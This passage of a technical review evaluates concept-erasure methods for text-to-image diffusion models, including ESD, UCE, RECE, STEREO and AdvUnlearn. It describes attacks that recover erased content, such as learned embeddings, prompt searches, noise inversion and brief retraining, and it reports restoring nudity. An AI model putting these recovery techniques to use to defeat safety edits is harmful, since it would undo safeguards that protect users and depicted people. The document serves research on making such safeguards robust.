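Pham and colleagues call Safe Latent Diffusion the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent, which seems odd given its 79.5%. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both sampling methods, so they had to design searches that accounted for the steering, and for Safe Latent Diffusion they could only approximate the steering. Safe Latent Diffusion was most resistant at its strongest setting, although that setting can turn a picture into a different one. At the medium setting, the adapted search recovered the objects slightly more often than the unedited model produces them from their names.

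Neither sampling method changes the weights, so neither removes anything, yet both resisted the standard search better than the methods that edit the model. This is probably because the sampler pushes away from churches whatever the prompt is, while an edit like ESD's mainly changes the response to one word. A low recovery rate anywhere in this section can therefore mean that the steering covers many inputs rather than that little knowledge is left.

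### Seven methods under several kinds of test

Three members of that group, Minh Pham, Niv Cohen and Chinmay Hegde, also worked on the study by Lu and colleagues, who tested whether a model that withstands text searches also withstands other kinds of input. The study covers UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, task vectors, gradient ascent and two methods designed to resist attacks, RECE and STEREO. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that could bring the concept back and edits the model against each one. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model to resist them.

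The researchers erased ten objects, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They then ran these tests:

- **Learned embedding.** The text input can be any vector. Recovery shows that some point in the space of embeddings still leads to the concept.
- **Searched prompt.** The search may use only real tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recovery shows that a prompt somebody could type still leads there.
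- **Inpainting.** The model receives a picture of the concept with the centre masked and fills in the gap. Recovery shows that it can complete the concept from its surroundings.
- **Half-finished image.** The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps, and the edited model runs the rest. Recovery shows that the edited model continues towards the concept once the layout is in place.
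- **Added noise.** The sampler adds extra random noise at every step, so that the picture can wander off its usual path. Recovery shows that the concept is within reach without any outside hint.
- **Classifier guidance.** A small separate network, trained to detect the concept in noisy pictures, pushes the sample towards it. Recovery shows that the edited model can still turn such a push into a recognisable picture.

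The next table gives class accuracy, in percent, for the ten objects. It leaves out styles because Lu and colleagues scored those by CLIP similarity to the artist's name. They added the classifier guidance test in the final version of their paper. The figures for that test come from an online summary of the paper, and the summary gives none for ESD-u.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
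|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Searched prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Half-finished, 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Half-finished, 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
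| Added noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 47.8 | – | 33.3 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Classifier and noise | 75.6 | 73.3 | – | 36.7 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |

Learned embeddings recovered about twice as much from ESD-x as from ESD-u. This is consistent with ESD-x editing only how the prompt affects the image, since a vector far enough from "church" can avoid the edit's effect. Still, ESD-u's 31.8% is far above the 1.0% measured with the concept's name.

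Searched prompts recovered less than learned embeddings from five of the seven methods, as expected, since the search has fewer inputs to choose from. For RECE, learned embeddings reached 58.2% and searched prompts only 7.2%, so testing only with prompts a person could type might suggest that RECE had nearly removed the concept. Searched prompts recovered more from task vectors and gradient ascent; for gradient ascent, they reached 6.5%, compared with 0.6% for learned embeddings. A search doesn't always find the best input available to it, so a failed search doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can produce.

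### Why half-finished churches get finished

For an ESD model, the results with half-finished images follow almost directly from the training target. The target for "church" is the unconditional prediction shifted away from churches along the guidance bracket. That bracket nearly vanishes once a noisy picture is clearly becoming a church, so the target is then almost the same as the unconditional prediction, which finishes the picture. If another model has brought a church to that stage, a perfectly trained ESD model should therefore complete it, even when the prompt is "church".

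UCE should do the same, for a simpler reason. Lu and colleagues used a blank prompt as the replacement, so "church" has roughly the same effect as no prompt. The sampler follows the unconditional prediction from the start, and nothing removes a steeple that is already in the half-finished picture. When the original model ran the first ten steps, UCE completed 62.1% of the objects, the highest figure in that test apart from the unedited model's 78.0%.

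More surprisingly, STEREO held at 6.3% against learned embeddings and at 3.2% when the original model had run five steps, but reached 21.2% after ten steps. Lu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1 and 2 points for the last two figures, so the jump is not due to chance. STEREO's training had covered text inputs that bring the concept back, and the resistance carried over only in part to half-finished pictures, which are a different kind of input.

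Task vectors failed on a different test. They stayed at 6.1% even after ten steps, but classifier guidance raised them to 30.2%. Perhaps the edited model rarely generates a church without guidance but can still do so when continually steered toward one.

### Two rows that need care

The inpainting figures are probably the least informative in the table, though they are the most alarming, because the mask covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier scores the whole of it, including the four fifths that came from the original model. Gradient ascent scored 61.7%, although Lu and colleagues write that it and STEREO filled the masked area with little or nothing meaningful. The classifier evidently still labels a picture as a French horn when the middle is only a smudge.

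CLIP similarity, measured only inside the mask, separates the methods better. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, the task vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector model also restored a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. But gradient ascent scored 24.8, higher than ESD-u at 23.9. Its pictures for an erased name already have an unusually high CLIP similarity to that name, which fits the earlier observation that gradient ascent tends to replace a concept with a neighbouring one. CLIP similarity can't easily distinguish a damaged image of the erased concept, such as a church, from an intact image of a neighbouring one, such as a castle.

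Added noise is an appealing test because the input contains no cue to the concept beyond its name. Lu and colleagues found that in some cases it brought back a church after both kinds of text search had failed. They conclude that models such as UCE and ESD-x still encode the concept and only steer weakly away from it. However, for each prompt they generated 24 pictures with different amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Choosing the best of 24 can raise the score even if the noise has no effect. ESD-x produces the erased object 3.6% of the time. If each of the 24 pictures independently had that chance, at least one would show the object in 1 − 0.964²⁴ ≈ 58% of cases, well above the 30.7% in the table.

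A second comparison is more convincing. Lu and colleagues also tried two ordinary samplers that add fresh noise at each step, unlike the standard sampler for these models, which adds none. With either sampler, ESD-x produced the erased object in about 20% of pictures, UCE in 17% to 18%, and ESD-u in 13% to 14%. Lu and colleagues do not say whether these figures involve any selection. If they don't, switching to another common sampler is enough to undo a good part of the erasure.

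Selection also makes the low figures more impressive. If STEREO had only a 1.1% chance of showing the object at least once in 24 attempts, the chance on each attempt was roughly 1 in 2,000.

Lu and colleagues also argue theoretically that random noise gives an edited model a nonzero probability of producing the concept. Their argument assumes that the model still produces a weak signal of the concept for some noisy images, which is what the test is meant to determine. That probability can also be too small for the concept ever to appear in practice, so the evidence has to come from the measured rates.

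### Did the input bring the concept along?

A recovered church may come more from the input than from the model. If a noisy picture already shows a faint nave and tower, a model that represents only stone, sky and windows could sharpen them into something the classifier labels a church.

As with relearning, the control is to run the same test on a model that never learned churches. Write R for a recovery rate. The share of the original ability that the edit left in place is then roughly

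(R_edited − R_never) / (R_original − R_never).

For UCE with half-finished images, R_edited is 62.1% and R_original is 78.0%. If R_never, the completion rate for a model that never learned the objects, were 10%, the share would be 52.1/68 = 77%. If it were 50%, the share would be 12.1/28 = 43%. Nobody has measured R_never for Stable Diffusion on this test. That would require retraining the model without the objects, which is expensive, but a smaller model would be enough for a first answer.

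A model unlearned by gradient ascent is the closest stand-in for one that never saw the concept. It completed only 3.2% of the same kind of half-finished images, so these images don't lead every model to complete the object. That argues against a very high R_never. But 3.2% is too low an estimate of R_never, for two reasons. Gradient ascent damages the model's other abilities, which makes it worse at completing any image, and it trains the model to make errors on exactly these pictures. A model that had never seen a church would have no such training and might finish the building well.

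Classifier guidance openly supplies information about the concept from outside the edited model. The guiding classifier is trained on examples of the concept, and its gradient indicates at every step which changes would make the picture look more like a church. The edited model contributes the ability to follow those directions and still produce a plausible picture. A different classifier gives the final score, which makes it less likely that the sampler is just producing patterns that fool the guiding classifier. When Lu and colleagues combined the guidance with added noise, UCE and ESD-x scored 75.6% and 73.3%, nearly the level of the unedited model, while gradient ascent scored 4.1%.

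### How much can 768 numbers hold?

A learned embedding can supply much less of the erased content itself. It is a single vector of 768 numbers, while the compressed version of one picture in Stable Diffusion has 16,384, and the same vector has to work for hundreds of different pictures. It can hardly contain the churches themselves, but it could contain a description that a model might use to assemble a church from parts that nobody erased.

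Some evidence suggests that the vectors carry information the names don't. For churches, Pham and colleagues got 87.4% from the ESD model with a learned embedding, compared with 79.6% from the unedited model prompted with the word "church". Participants in the style study also rated the recovered pictures as closer to the artists' work than the unedited model's own imitations. The search may have picked up features of the example pictures, or it may have found a purer prompt than the ordinary word, which the model learned from captions that mention churches for many different reasons.

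Pham and colleagues were aware of the objection and ran the control the other tests lack. They trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and the other on only nine. They also compared concepts that Stable Diffusion's training data covers well with concepts it probably doesn't contain. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse when the model had not learned the concept.

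This is good evidence that a successful inversion depends on what the model already knows. But an inversion that does significantly worse may still partly succeed, and handwritten digits share fewer parts with one another than churches do with castles. Without R_never for each object, we can't use the 65.9% for ESD-x to calculate how much knowledge survived, though R_never would have to be very high to account for that figure without any surviving knowledge.

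Pham and colleagues also fed vectors learned on the edited models to the original model, and these produced the erased concept there too. They take this as a sign that erasure only moves the concept elsewhere in the input space. The result shows that the edited and original models respond to these vectors in much the same way. But the vectors could still be building the concept from its parts, since a description of a stone building with a steeple would also produce a church in both models.

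### The noise behind a photograph

Starting noise can carry more outside information than any other input. As the first section mentioned, Rusanovsky and colleagues got edited models to rebuild photographs from it. They tested nine erasure methods on concepts including churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a freshwater fish) and Van Gogh's paintings. The rebuilt pictures were accurate, with a typical error per pixel of about 6% of the brightness range or less. Smooth pictures, such as parachutes against the sky, came out better than brickwork and brushstrokes.

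That alone means little, because the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture. A sampler that adds no fresh noise turns each starting noise into one picture, and in the ideal case the process can run backwards from any picture to its noise, whether or not the model retains the concept shown. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore asked how probable the noise was. They reasoned that if churches had been removed from a model, a photograph of a church should lead back to noise that the sampler would hardly ever draw.

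To judge what counts as improbable, they used the same edited model to find the noise behind photographs of unrelated everyday scenes. They then measured how far each set of noises lay from truly random noise, and divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means the noise behind photographs of churches is about as probable as the noise behind unrelated ones. In their made-up example of a thorough erasure, the ratio is 43. The highest ratio they measured was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one, and some ratios were below 1.

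The comparison with unrelated photographs is sensible, but it does not show that the edited model is at all likely to produce a church. "Likelihood" here means the probability density of the random noise, which depends only on the vector's length (determined by the sum of its squared values). Noise of about the right length therefore passes the test, whatever pattern it contains. The vectors that lead to churches could be such a tiny fraction of all vectors of that length that no user would ever come across one by chance.

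In one test, Rusanovsky and colleagues used a picture that no model should have learned to generate. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them and looked for noise from which the model would generate the shuffled picture. The negative log likelihood of the noise, which is higher for less probable noise, was 23,050 for the intact photograph and 23,890 for the shuffled one. For random noise with 16,384 values, it averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90. The intact photograph is therefore about two standard deviations below the average, and the shuffled one is about seven above it. The model also reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately, with a typical error of about 18% of the brightness range.

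Inversion therefore doesn't work equally well for every picture, and the measure does respond to how unusual a picture is for the model. But shuffled patches are far more unusual than an unfamiliar kind of building. A model with no knowledge of churches could still generate straight edges, masonry and clouds, so it might need only slightly improbable noise to produce a church. The unrelated photographs don't rule this out either, because they show things the model has learned. Photographs of something absent from its training data would be a better comparison. If the noise recovered from those looked just as ordinary, the result for churches wouldn't show whether the model had kept the concept.

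In a further experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten clearly different starting noises for each photograph they tried. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, since an edit would have to block all of them. Their procedure starts by finding different compressed pictures that the decoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns compressed pictures into pixels, renders as nearly the same photograph. Much of the variety in starting noises probably comes from the decoder, which concept erasure leaves unchanged, and would appear for a photograph of anything.

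### Inversion without text

The inversions by Rusanovsky and colleagues used a caption for each photograph, so the text might have contributed to the recovery. *TINA* (2026) searches without text for a path from starting noise to picture, using only the unconditional prediction, and still regenerates erased content. The paper concludes that current methods obscure visual knowledge rather than erase it.

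Its successor, *TINA+* (2026), argues that accurate inversion is not enough for a reliable test, because a search can find an abnormal path that reproduces the picture without reflecting how the model normally generates one. *TINA+* therefore requires noisy pictures along the path to keep the statistics that diffusion would normally give them. This partly answers the objection about starting noise, since it rules out some of the ways a picture could pass through the model unchanged.

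*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models with Van Gogh's style erased. The table shows how often a classifier trained on 129 artists recognised the style.

| Method | Artist's name | Learned embedding | Text-free inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 8% | 60% |
| Anchor concept | 12% | 14% | 72% |
| RECE | 18% | 40% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
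| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two middle columns rank the methods differently from Lu and colleagues' tests on objects. Learned embeddings had only an 8% success rate against ESD here, far lower than against ESD-x for objects. The concept and the classifier are both different, and a search for embeddings can also be less successful in one laboratory than in another.

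Text-free inversion recovered most of the style from models edited with every earlier method, including STEREO, where learned embeddings recovered almost nothing. This is expected for ESD, because its loss does not constrain the unconditional prediction.

VisualErase closes that gap by training the unconditional prediction directly. Xiang and colleagues made realistic versions of pictures in Van Gogh's style, with the same scene and composition. Training adds noise to the stylised picture and teaches the network to predict whatever noise would leave the realistic one behind:

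target = (x − α · realistic version) / σ.

For the example pixel, with x = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, suppose the realistic version has a brightness of 0.70. The target is then (0.5 − 0.56)/0.6 = −0.10. The network learns this target both with the picture's prompt and with a blank one.

The 0% in the last row is evidence that, at least for *TINA+*, the outcome depends on the model and not only on the picture. If starting noise could reproduce a Van Gogh in any model, whatever its weights, the style would have appeared here too.

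But the zero cannot replace the missing control, because a model that had never seen a Van Gogh might score above zero. It would have no particular reason to turn swirling brushwork into a realistic scene, and might reproduce the brushwork fairly well. VisualErase trains its model to redirect noisy pictures in this style, with or without a prompt, and to leave the realistic versions alone. To treat the two differently, the network needs some internal trace of what sets the style apart, so the method may be the most thorough steering in the table rather than removal.

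A remedy in *M-ErasureBench* (2026) shows the same dependence. At one point during sampling, it overwrites the parts of the picture that match the unwanted concept with fresh noise, which would destroy a church introduced by the starting noise. When the edited model's weights are available, the method locates those parts using the model's own attention to the concept's name. This can work only if the model still connects the word "church" with the places in the picture where a church is forming.

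## Does a little further training bring the concept back?

Tests with fixed weights give only indirect evidence of whether a concept is gone from the weights. Further training is a more direct test, because an edited model that retained nothing about churches should relearn them no faster than a model that never learned them. As noted in the first section, the test needs that second model as a control, given the same further training.

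### The control

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn this into a condition that a good edit should meet:

accuracy(edited model after training) ≤ accuracy(never-trained model after the same training).

The researchers tested this on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They tried to make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 forget a tenth of its airplane pictures, choosing airplanes that look unlike the others. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%, about the same as a control classifier that never saw them. The researchers then trained both the edited classifiers and the control further, using only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the airplanes chosen for forgetting rose to nearly 100% in the edited classifiers but stayed at 50% in the control. Both had the same additional training data,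 so the gap of about 50 points must come from something the edit left behind.

For typical airplanes, by contrast, edited classifiers behaved much like the control, presumably because the other airplanes a classifier has seen are enough for it to recognise an ordinary one.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives a possible reason for such fast recoveries. Many unlearning methods appear to succeed mainly because the features in a network's last layer no longer line up with the classifier that uses them. If so, further training only has to line them up again.

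### Training on pictures of the concept

Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects, including churches, and the styles of five painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the edited models in two ways. The first was 500 steps of DreamBooth, which teaches a model a subject from a small set of pictures. The second was about 200 steps of ESD's training, reversed to push the model toward the concept. When they timed both methods on one object, each took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. The table shows class accuracy.

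| Edit | Original | Erased | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, ten objects | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| ESD, churches only | 77.0% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| UCE, ten objects | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| UCE, churches only | 77.0% | 25.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both edits suppress concepts without eliminating them. That may well be true, but they didn't run DreamBooth on a model that had never been trained on the concept. This control is important because people use DreamBooth to teach models new things, such as what a particular dog looks like, so it would probably teach churches to a model that had never been trained on them. Some of the scores can't come from surviving knowledge. On ESD models, the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio's style reached 0.971 after DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model. In another case,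 DreamBooth lowered the score for golf balls on the UCE model from 68.5% to 15.0%.

Their formal definition has the same problem. An erasure fails if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives the concept any probability above zero, so even a model never trained on churches might fail.

Reversed ESD trains the edited model towards a prediction for "church", but the paper doesn't make clear whether that prediction comes from the original model or the edited one. In a perfectly trained ESD model, the guidance bracket for "church" points away from churches, so reinforcing it would not bring them back. The near-complete recovery therefore suggests that the target came from the original model. If so, the edited model was trained on predictions from a model that could still draw churches, and the 76.7% is weak evidence of what ESD left in the weights.

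*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* compares six edits under identical retraining. The original model generated 2,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style, and each edited model trained on them for 100 steps, one picture at a time. Before retraining, the style was absent from 99% of the pictures made with CeFlune, the paper's own erasure method. That share fell to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn was the most resistant to retraining, with its share falling only from 92% to 72.5%.

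Further training undid the erasure most completely for the method that had hidden the style most thoroughly. The pictures and the number of steps were the same for every method, so the differences must come from the edits. But without a comparison model never trained on Van Gogh's work, nobody can tell whether CeFlune relearned the style unusually fast or AdvUnlearn unusually slowly.

### Training on pictures without the concept

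Training on new pictures that contain no trace of an erased concept can't teach the model that concept directly. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used this kind of training to test seven erasure methods. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then trained on pictures of subjects such as trout, bees and roses. They use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept under such training.

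The table shows how often four of the edited models produced the erased concepts before and after further training. EraseDiff is another method that retrains the weights, and MACE combines a formula-based edit, like UCE's, with some training.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
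| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The celebrity results are the best evidence here that the weights of an edited image generator still hold the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues also didn't include a control model that had never been trained on the concept, but the result is fairly easy to guess, because a model that has never seen Andrew Garfield can't work out his face from pictures of ten other people.

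Resurgence was weaker in some cases. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters, ESD's rate rose from zero to 10%. With ESD, resurgence increased as they erased more concepts at once, so the 95.0% for 100 celebrities may be close to a worst case.

"Unrelated" is also a loose term here, since the new pictures often showed things of the same kind as the erased concept. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested a wider range. After erasing golf balls, they trained on ten other concepts in turn, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used negative prompts to keep golf balls out of the training pictures, and a classifier to discard any pictures that still showed them.

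*The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that golf balls returned in 34% of ESD-u's pictures after four concepts and 54% after all ten, compared with 98% for the original model. UCE went from 1% to 11%, MACE from zero to 15% and Receler from zero to 4%. A control would be more useful here than for faces, because a model trained on golf clubs, tees and tennis balls but not golf balls might well draw a golf ball as a small ball on a tee.

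UCE's resistance in these tests doesn't mean that it removed more. Learned embeddings recovered most erased objects from UCE models, and training on pictures of the concept also brought many of them back. UCE changes only how the cross-attention layers respond to particular words, and training on pictures of other people should do little to change that response. If a concept returns after unrelated training, that is therefore good evidence that the model still had the knowledge, but failure to return is only weak evidence of removal.

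### Why would unrelated pictures help?

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the concept's return to the way most erasure training works. One part of the loss pushes the concept away but never settles at a minimum. Another part preserves everything else, which keeps the weights near their original values. Ordinary training would not have left the weights where erasure puts them, and more ordinary training can move them back toward the original model.

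Siddiqui and colleagues similarly found that their classifiers resisted relearning better when edits moved the weights further from the original. But distance can't fully explain resistance in image generators, because UCE leaves most of the network unchanged and still resists unrelated training.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof for a much simpler model, in which the noise prediction is a matrix W multiplied by the noisy picture x. They assume that erasure has made W zero along the directions that represent the concept. They argue that if the new training overlaps with those directions, it will change W there, so some resurgence is inevitable.

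The proof doesn't establish that the concept itself returns. Suppose the new pictures contain nothing along the concept's directions, so that everything x contains there is noise. The best W along those directions is then 1/σ, and the estimate of the clean picture is

(x − σ · x/σ) / α = 0.

Training has changed the weights, but the model has learned to clear these directions, not to draw the concept. The starting assumption is also that the model has no knowledge of the concept left, so the proof applies equally to an edited model and to one that never learned the concept. The measured return of celebrities is much better evidence than this theory.

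In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues identified erased concepts in seconds by comparing the original and edited weights, without generating any pictures. This shows that the change in the weights carries information about the erased concept, but not that the edited model alone retains it.

### Could related knowledge explain it?

A model may relearn churches quickly because it retains related concepts such as castles, towers and stained glass. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about nudity, which is easier to relearn because the model retains the concept of skin. The typical airplanes in Siddiqui and colleagues' tests show the same effect, since even the control did well on them.

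The tests by George and colleagues also fit this explanation. Receler and MACE resisted the return of golf balls fairly well, but nudity rose from zero to 61% with Receler and from 16% to 70% with MACE. A model that can draw people has most of what it needs to draw them naked, and no developer would want to remove all of those abilities.

This is a good objection to treating fast relearning as proof by itself, especially for broad concepts and for training on pictures of the concept. The objection is much weaker for a particular person's face, or for the unusual airplanes, where the control stayed at 50%. Churches are probably in between.

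A control that takes less compute than retraining Stable Diffusion would be to teach the edited model an unfamiliar kind of building, using the same number of pictures and steps as for churches. If the model relearned churches much faster than it learned the new kind, its knowledge of related buildings would be a less likely explanation for the speed. The comparison would be imperfect because some kinds of building are easier to draw than others.

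### Making a model harder to retrain

Gao and colleagues built a defence called meta-unlearning. While erasing a concept, their program simulates a few steps of training on it, then adjusts the weights so that this training would go badly. If g_c is the gradient of the loss on pictures of the concept and g_r the gradient on pictures the model should keep, the adjustment reduces

‖g_c‖² and g_c · g_r.

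When g_c is smaller, the first steps of retraining restore less of the concept. When the product g_c · g_r is negative, a step that improves pictures of the concept makes related, harmless pictures worse. Retraining the model to restore nudity should therefore also damage its ability to draw women.

The next table shows the percentage of the edited model's pictures that contained nudity, before and after 300 steps of training on harmful or harmless pictures. The figure for the original model was 97%.

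| Edit | Before training | After harmful pictures | After harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 6% | 35% | 15% |
| – with defence | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| UCE | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| – with defence | 1% | 25% | 4% |
| RECE | 5% | 23% | 8% |
| – with defence | 4% | 13% | 6% |

The defence is better at preventing a concept from returning by accident than at stopping someone who is trying to restore it. With ESD-u, it almost completely prevented nudity from returning after harmless training, but 300 steps of training on harmful pictures still brought nudity back in a quarter of the images. The defence slightly reduced ordinary image quality, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance from 16.0 to 17.0 for ESD-u.

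Yuan and colleagues' method, DiMUM, trains the model to memorise other pictures under the concept's prompt, much as Selective Amnesia does. Because this loss has a definite minimum, training can converge on new weights, and they report that the concept is less likely to return when the model is retrained on pictures without it. They reason that memorising the new pictures makes the model forget the old ones. But the new pictures are tied to the concept's prompt, so other inputs might still elicit the old knowledge.

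Siddiqui and colleagues push the weights away from the original model during unlearning. In the classifiers they tested, this resisted relearning significantly better than methods that change only the outputs or the internal features. TAR, a defence designed for language models, added no resistance. However, moving the weights further doesn't in itself remove anything, since reordering the neurons inside a network can move its weights a long way without changing any output.

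Slow relearning can be as misleading as fast relearning. Meta-unlearning makes the first steps of training less effective, but it can do this while the model retains much of what it learned. AdvUnlearn resisted retraining on Van Gogh's style far better than the five other edits, yet text-free inversion, described in the previous section, recovered most of the style. One possible reason is that AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings, while the retraining added new weights only to the image-generating network. That network may have kept the ability to produce Van Gogh's style, while the edited encoder made it harder for training to reconnect the style to his name.

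## Do stronger objectives remove more, and what do they cost?

Two kinds of training resist recovery of the concept better than ESD does. The first, which includes gradient ascent and task vectors, makes the model less likely to produce pictures of the concept. The second, adversarial unlearning, searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them. Neither objective measures whether the weights still encode the concept, because the first rewards bad predictions for churches and the second rewards failed attacks. A low recovery rate could therefore mean that the concept was removed, that the model is steered away from it on more inputs, or that the generator is damaged.

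### Training against the attacks

Adversarial unlearning adds a search to an ordinary erasure loss. Li and colleagues write the search as a hunt for a prompt c* that minimises

‖ε′(x, c*) − ε(x, church)‖²,

where ε′ is the edited network and ε the original one. A small value means that the edited model responds to c* as the original did to "church". AdvUnlearn then puts c* in place of "church" in the erasure loss, ‖ε′(x, c*) − target‖², and repeats the search on the updated model. Each round closes one route back to the concept, so the next search has to find another.

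*R.A.C.E* (2024), an early method of this kind built on ESD, found that searching at a single noise level is enough to find an embedding that brings the concept back. The search should therefore need little enough compute to run inside a training loop.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports that adding the attacks to training significantly harmed the model's other pictures. It offers two remedies: an extra loss that preserves output for a list of harmless prompts, and training the text encoder instead of the image network. The second also matters a lot for resistance to attacks. When Li and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the image network, a prompt search still recovered nudity in 64.8% of cases, compared with 73.2% for ESD. *TEA* (2026) also finds that edits to the text encoder resist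 attacks better, but says that AdvUnlearn's training takes a lot of compute and harms image quality.

The text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn is robust, but it is a poor example of concept removal. The same encoder can be plugged into different diffusion models, where it changes the input to the image network but not the network's weights. Anything those weights encode about churches therefore remains.

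RECE, the method of Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, runs a similar loop without gradient training. It starts with a UCE edit of the key and value matrices W, and then continues as follows:

1. It finds the embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices give nearly the old output for "church", by minimising Σ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖².
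2. It applies UCE to c′, so that c′ now gives the output for a blank prompt.
3. It repeats both steps, for three rounds in total with nudity and one with an artist's style.

Each step has an exact formula, and the whole edit takes three seconds.

An example with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices shows why a concept can still be recovered after UCE. Let the embedding of "church" be 1, the old W be 1 and the desired output be 0. UCE also penalises changes to W, with a weight of 0.1 in these experiments, so W falls only to 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. An input of 11 then gives the old output of 1 again. Erasing that input as well would shrink W a further 1,200-fold or so. In a real matrix, such a long vector can overlap with many other words, and Gong and colleagues found that erasing unrestricted embeddings badly damaged unrelated pictures. The λ term prevents this by keeping the recovered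 input, c′, short. At λ = 0.1, c′ is about 0.84, and erasing it shrinks W only eightfold.

Images generated from the 4,703 test prompts showed 66 exposed body parts with RECE, compared with 186 with UCE. But RECE edits only the key and value matrices, and learned embeddings still brought back erased objects in more than half of the pictures.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *STEREO*, separate the search from the final erasure. In the first stage, they use adversarial training only to find weaknesses, and collect the prompts that bring the concept back. In the second, they erase the concept in a single round of training, which should do less damage than many rounds. The loss for this stage is compositional: it combines the unwanted prompts with an anchor concept that the picture should show, as in "a building, but not a church". Objectives of this type generally have a target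 like

ε(x) + a · [ε(x, anchor) − ε(x)] − η · average of [ε(x, c*) − ε(x)].

For the example pixel, the prediction for "building" is 0.24. If the bracketed term averages 0.10 over the unwanted prompts and a = η = 1, the target is 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.14, compared with 0.10 for ESD. So one of the most robust methods in the tests by Lu and colleagues still trains a model to steer, but it covers many more inputs than ESD and also gives the model a concept to steer toward, in this case "building".

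That coverage is mostly limited to text. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, text-free inversion succeeded against STEREO 94% of the time, while every other listed attack had a success rate of 0%.

### The price in other pictures

Lu and colleagues also measured how each edit affected concepts it was supposed to leave alone. For each of their 13 erased concepts, they generated ten pictures of each of the other 12. The pictures showed the right object 75.0% of the time with UCE, 71.7% with RECE, 71.3% with ESD-x, 70.4% with ESD-u, 60.4% with task vectors, 52.8% with STEREO and 52.2% with gradient ascent. The unedited model scored 78.0% on the same objects in another of their tests, so STEREO and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the other concepts by about a third.

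The three methods that best resisted learned embeddings also had the lowest scores on other concepts. Lu and colleagues see this as a trade-off, but greater robustness doesn't always come with a much lower score. Learned embeddings recovered only half as much from ESD-u as from ESD-x, and ESD-u scored just one point lower on other concepts.

Removing a concept shouldn't in itself degrade other concepts this much. A model that had never seen a church would have no reason to draw worse garbage trucks. It might reasonably draw worse chapels, and Lu and colleagues raise the same difficulty for art, asking whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken a model's ability to imitate Edvard Munch. But most of the concepts in this test have little in common, so the losses look like a sign of imprecise editing rather than deep removal.

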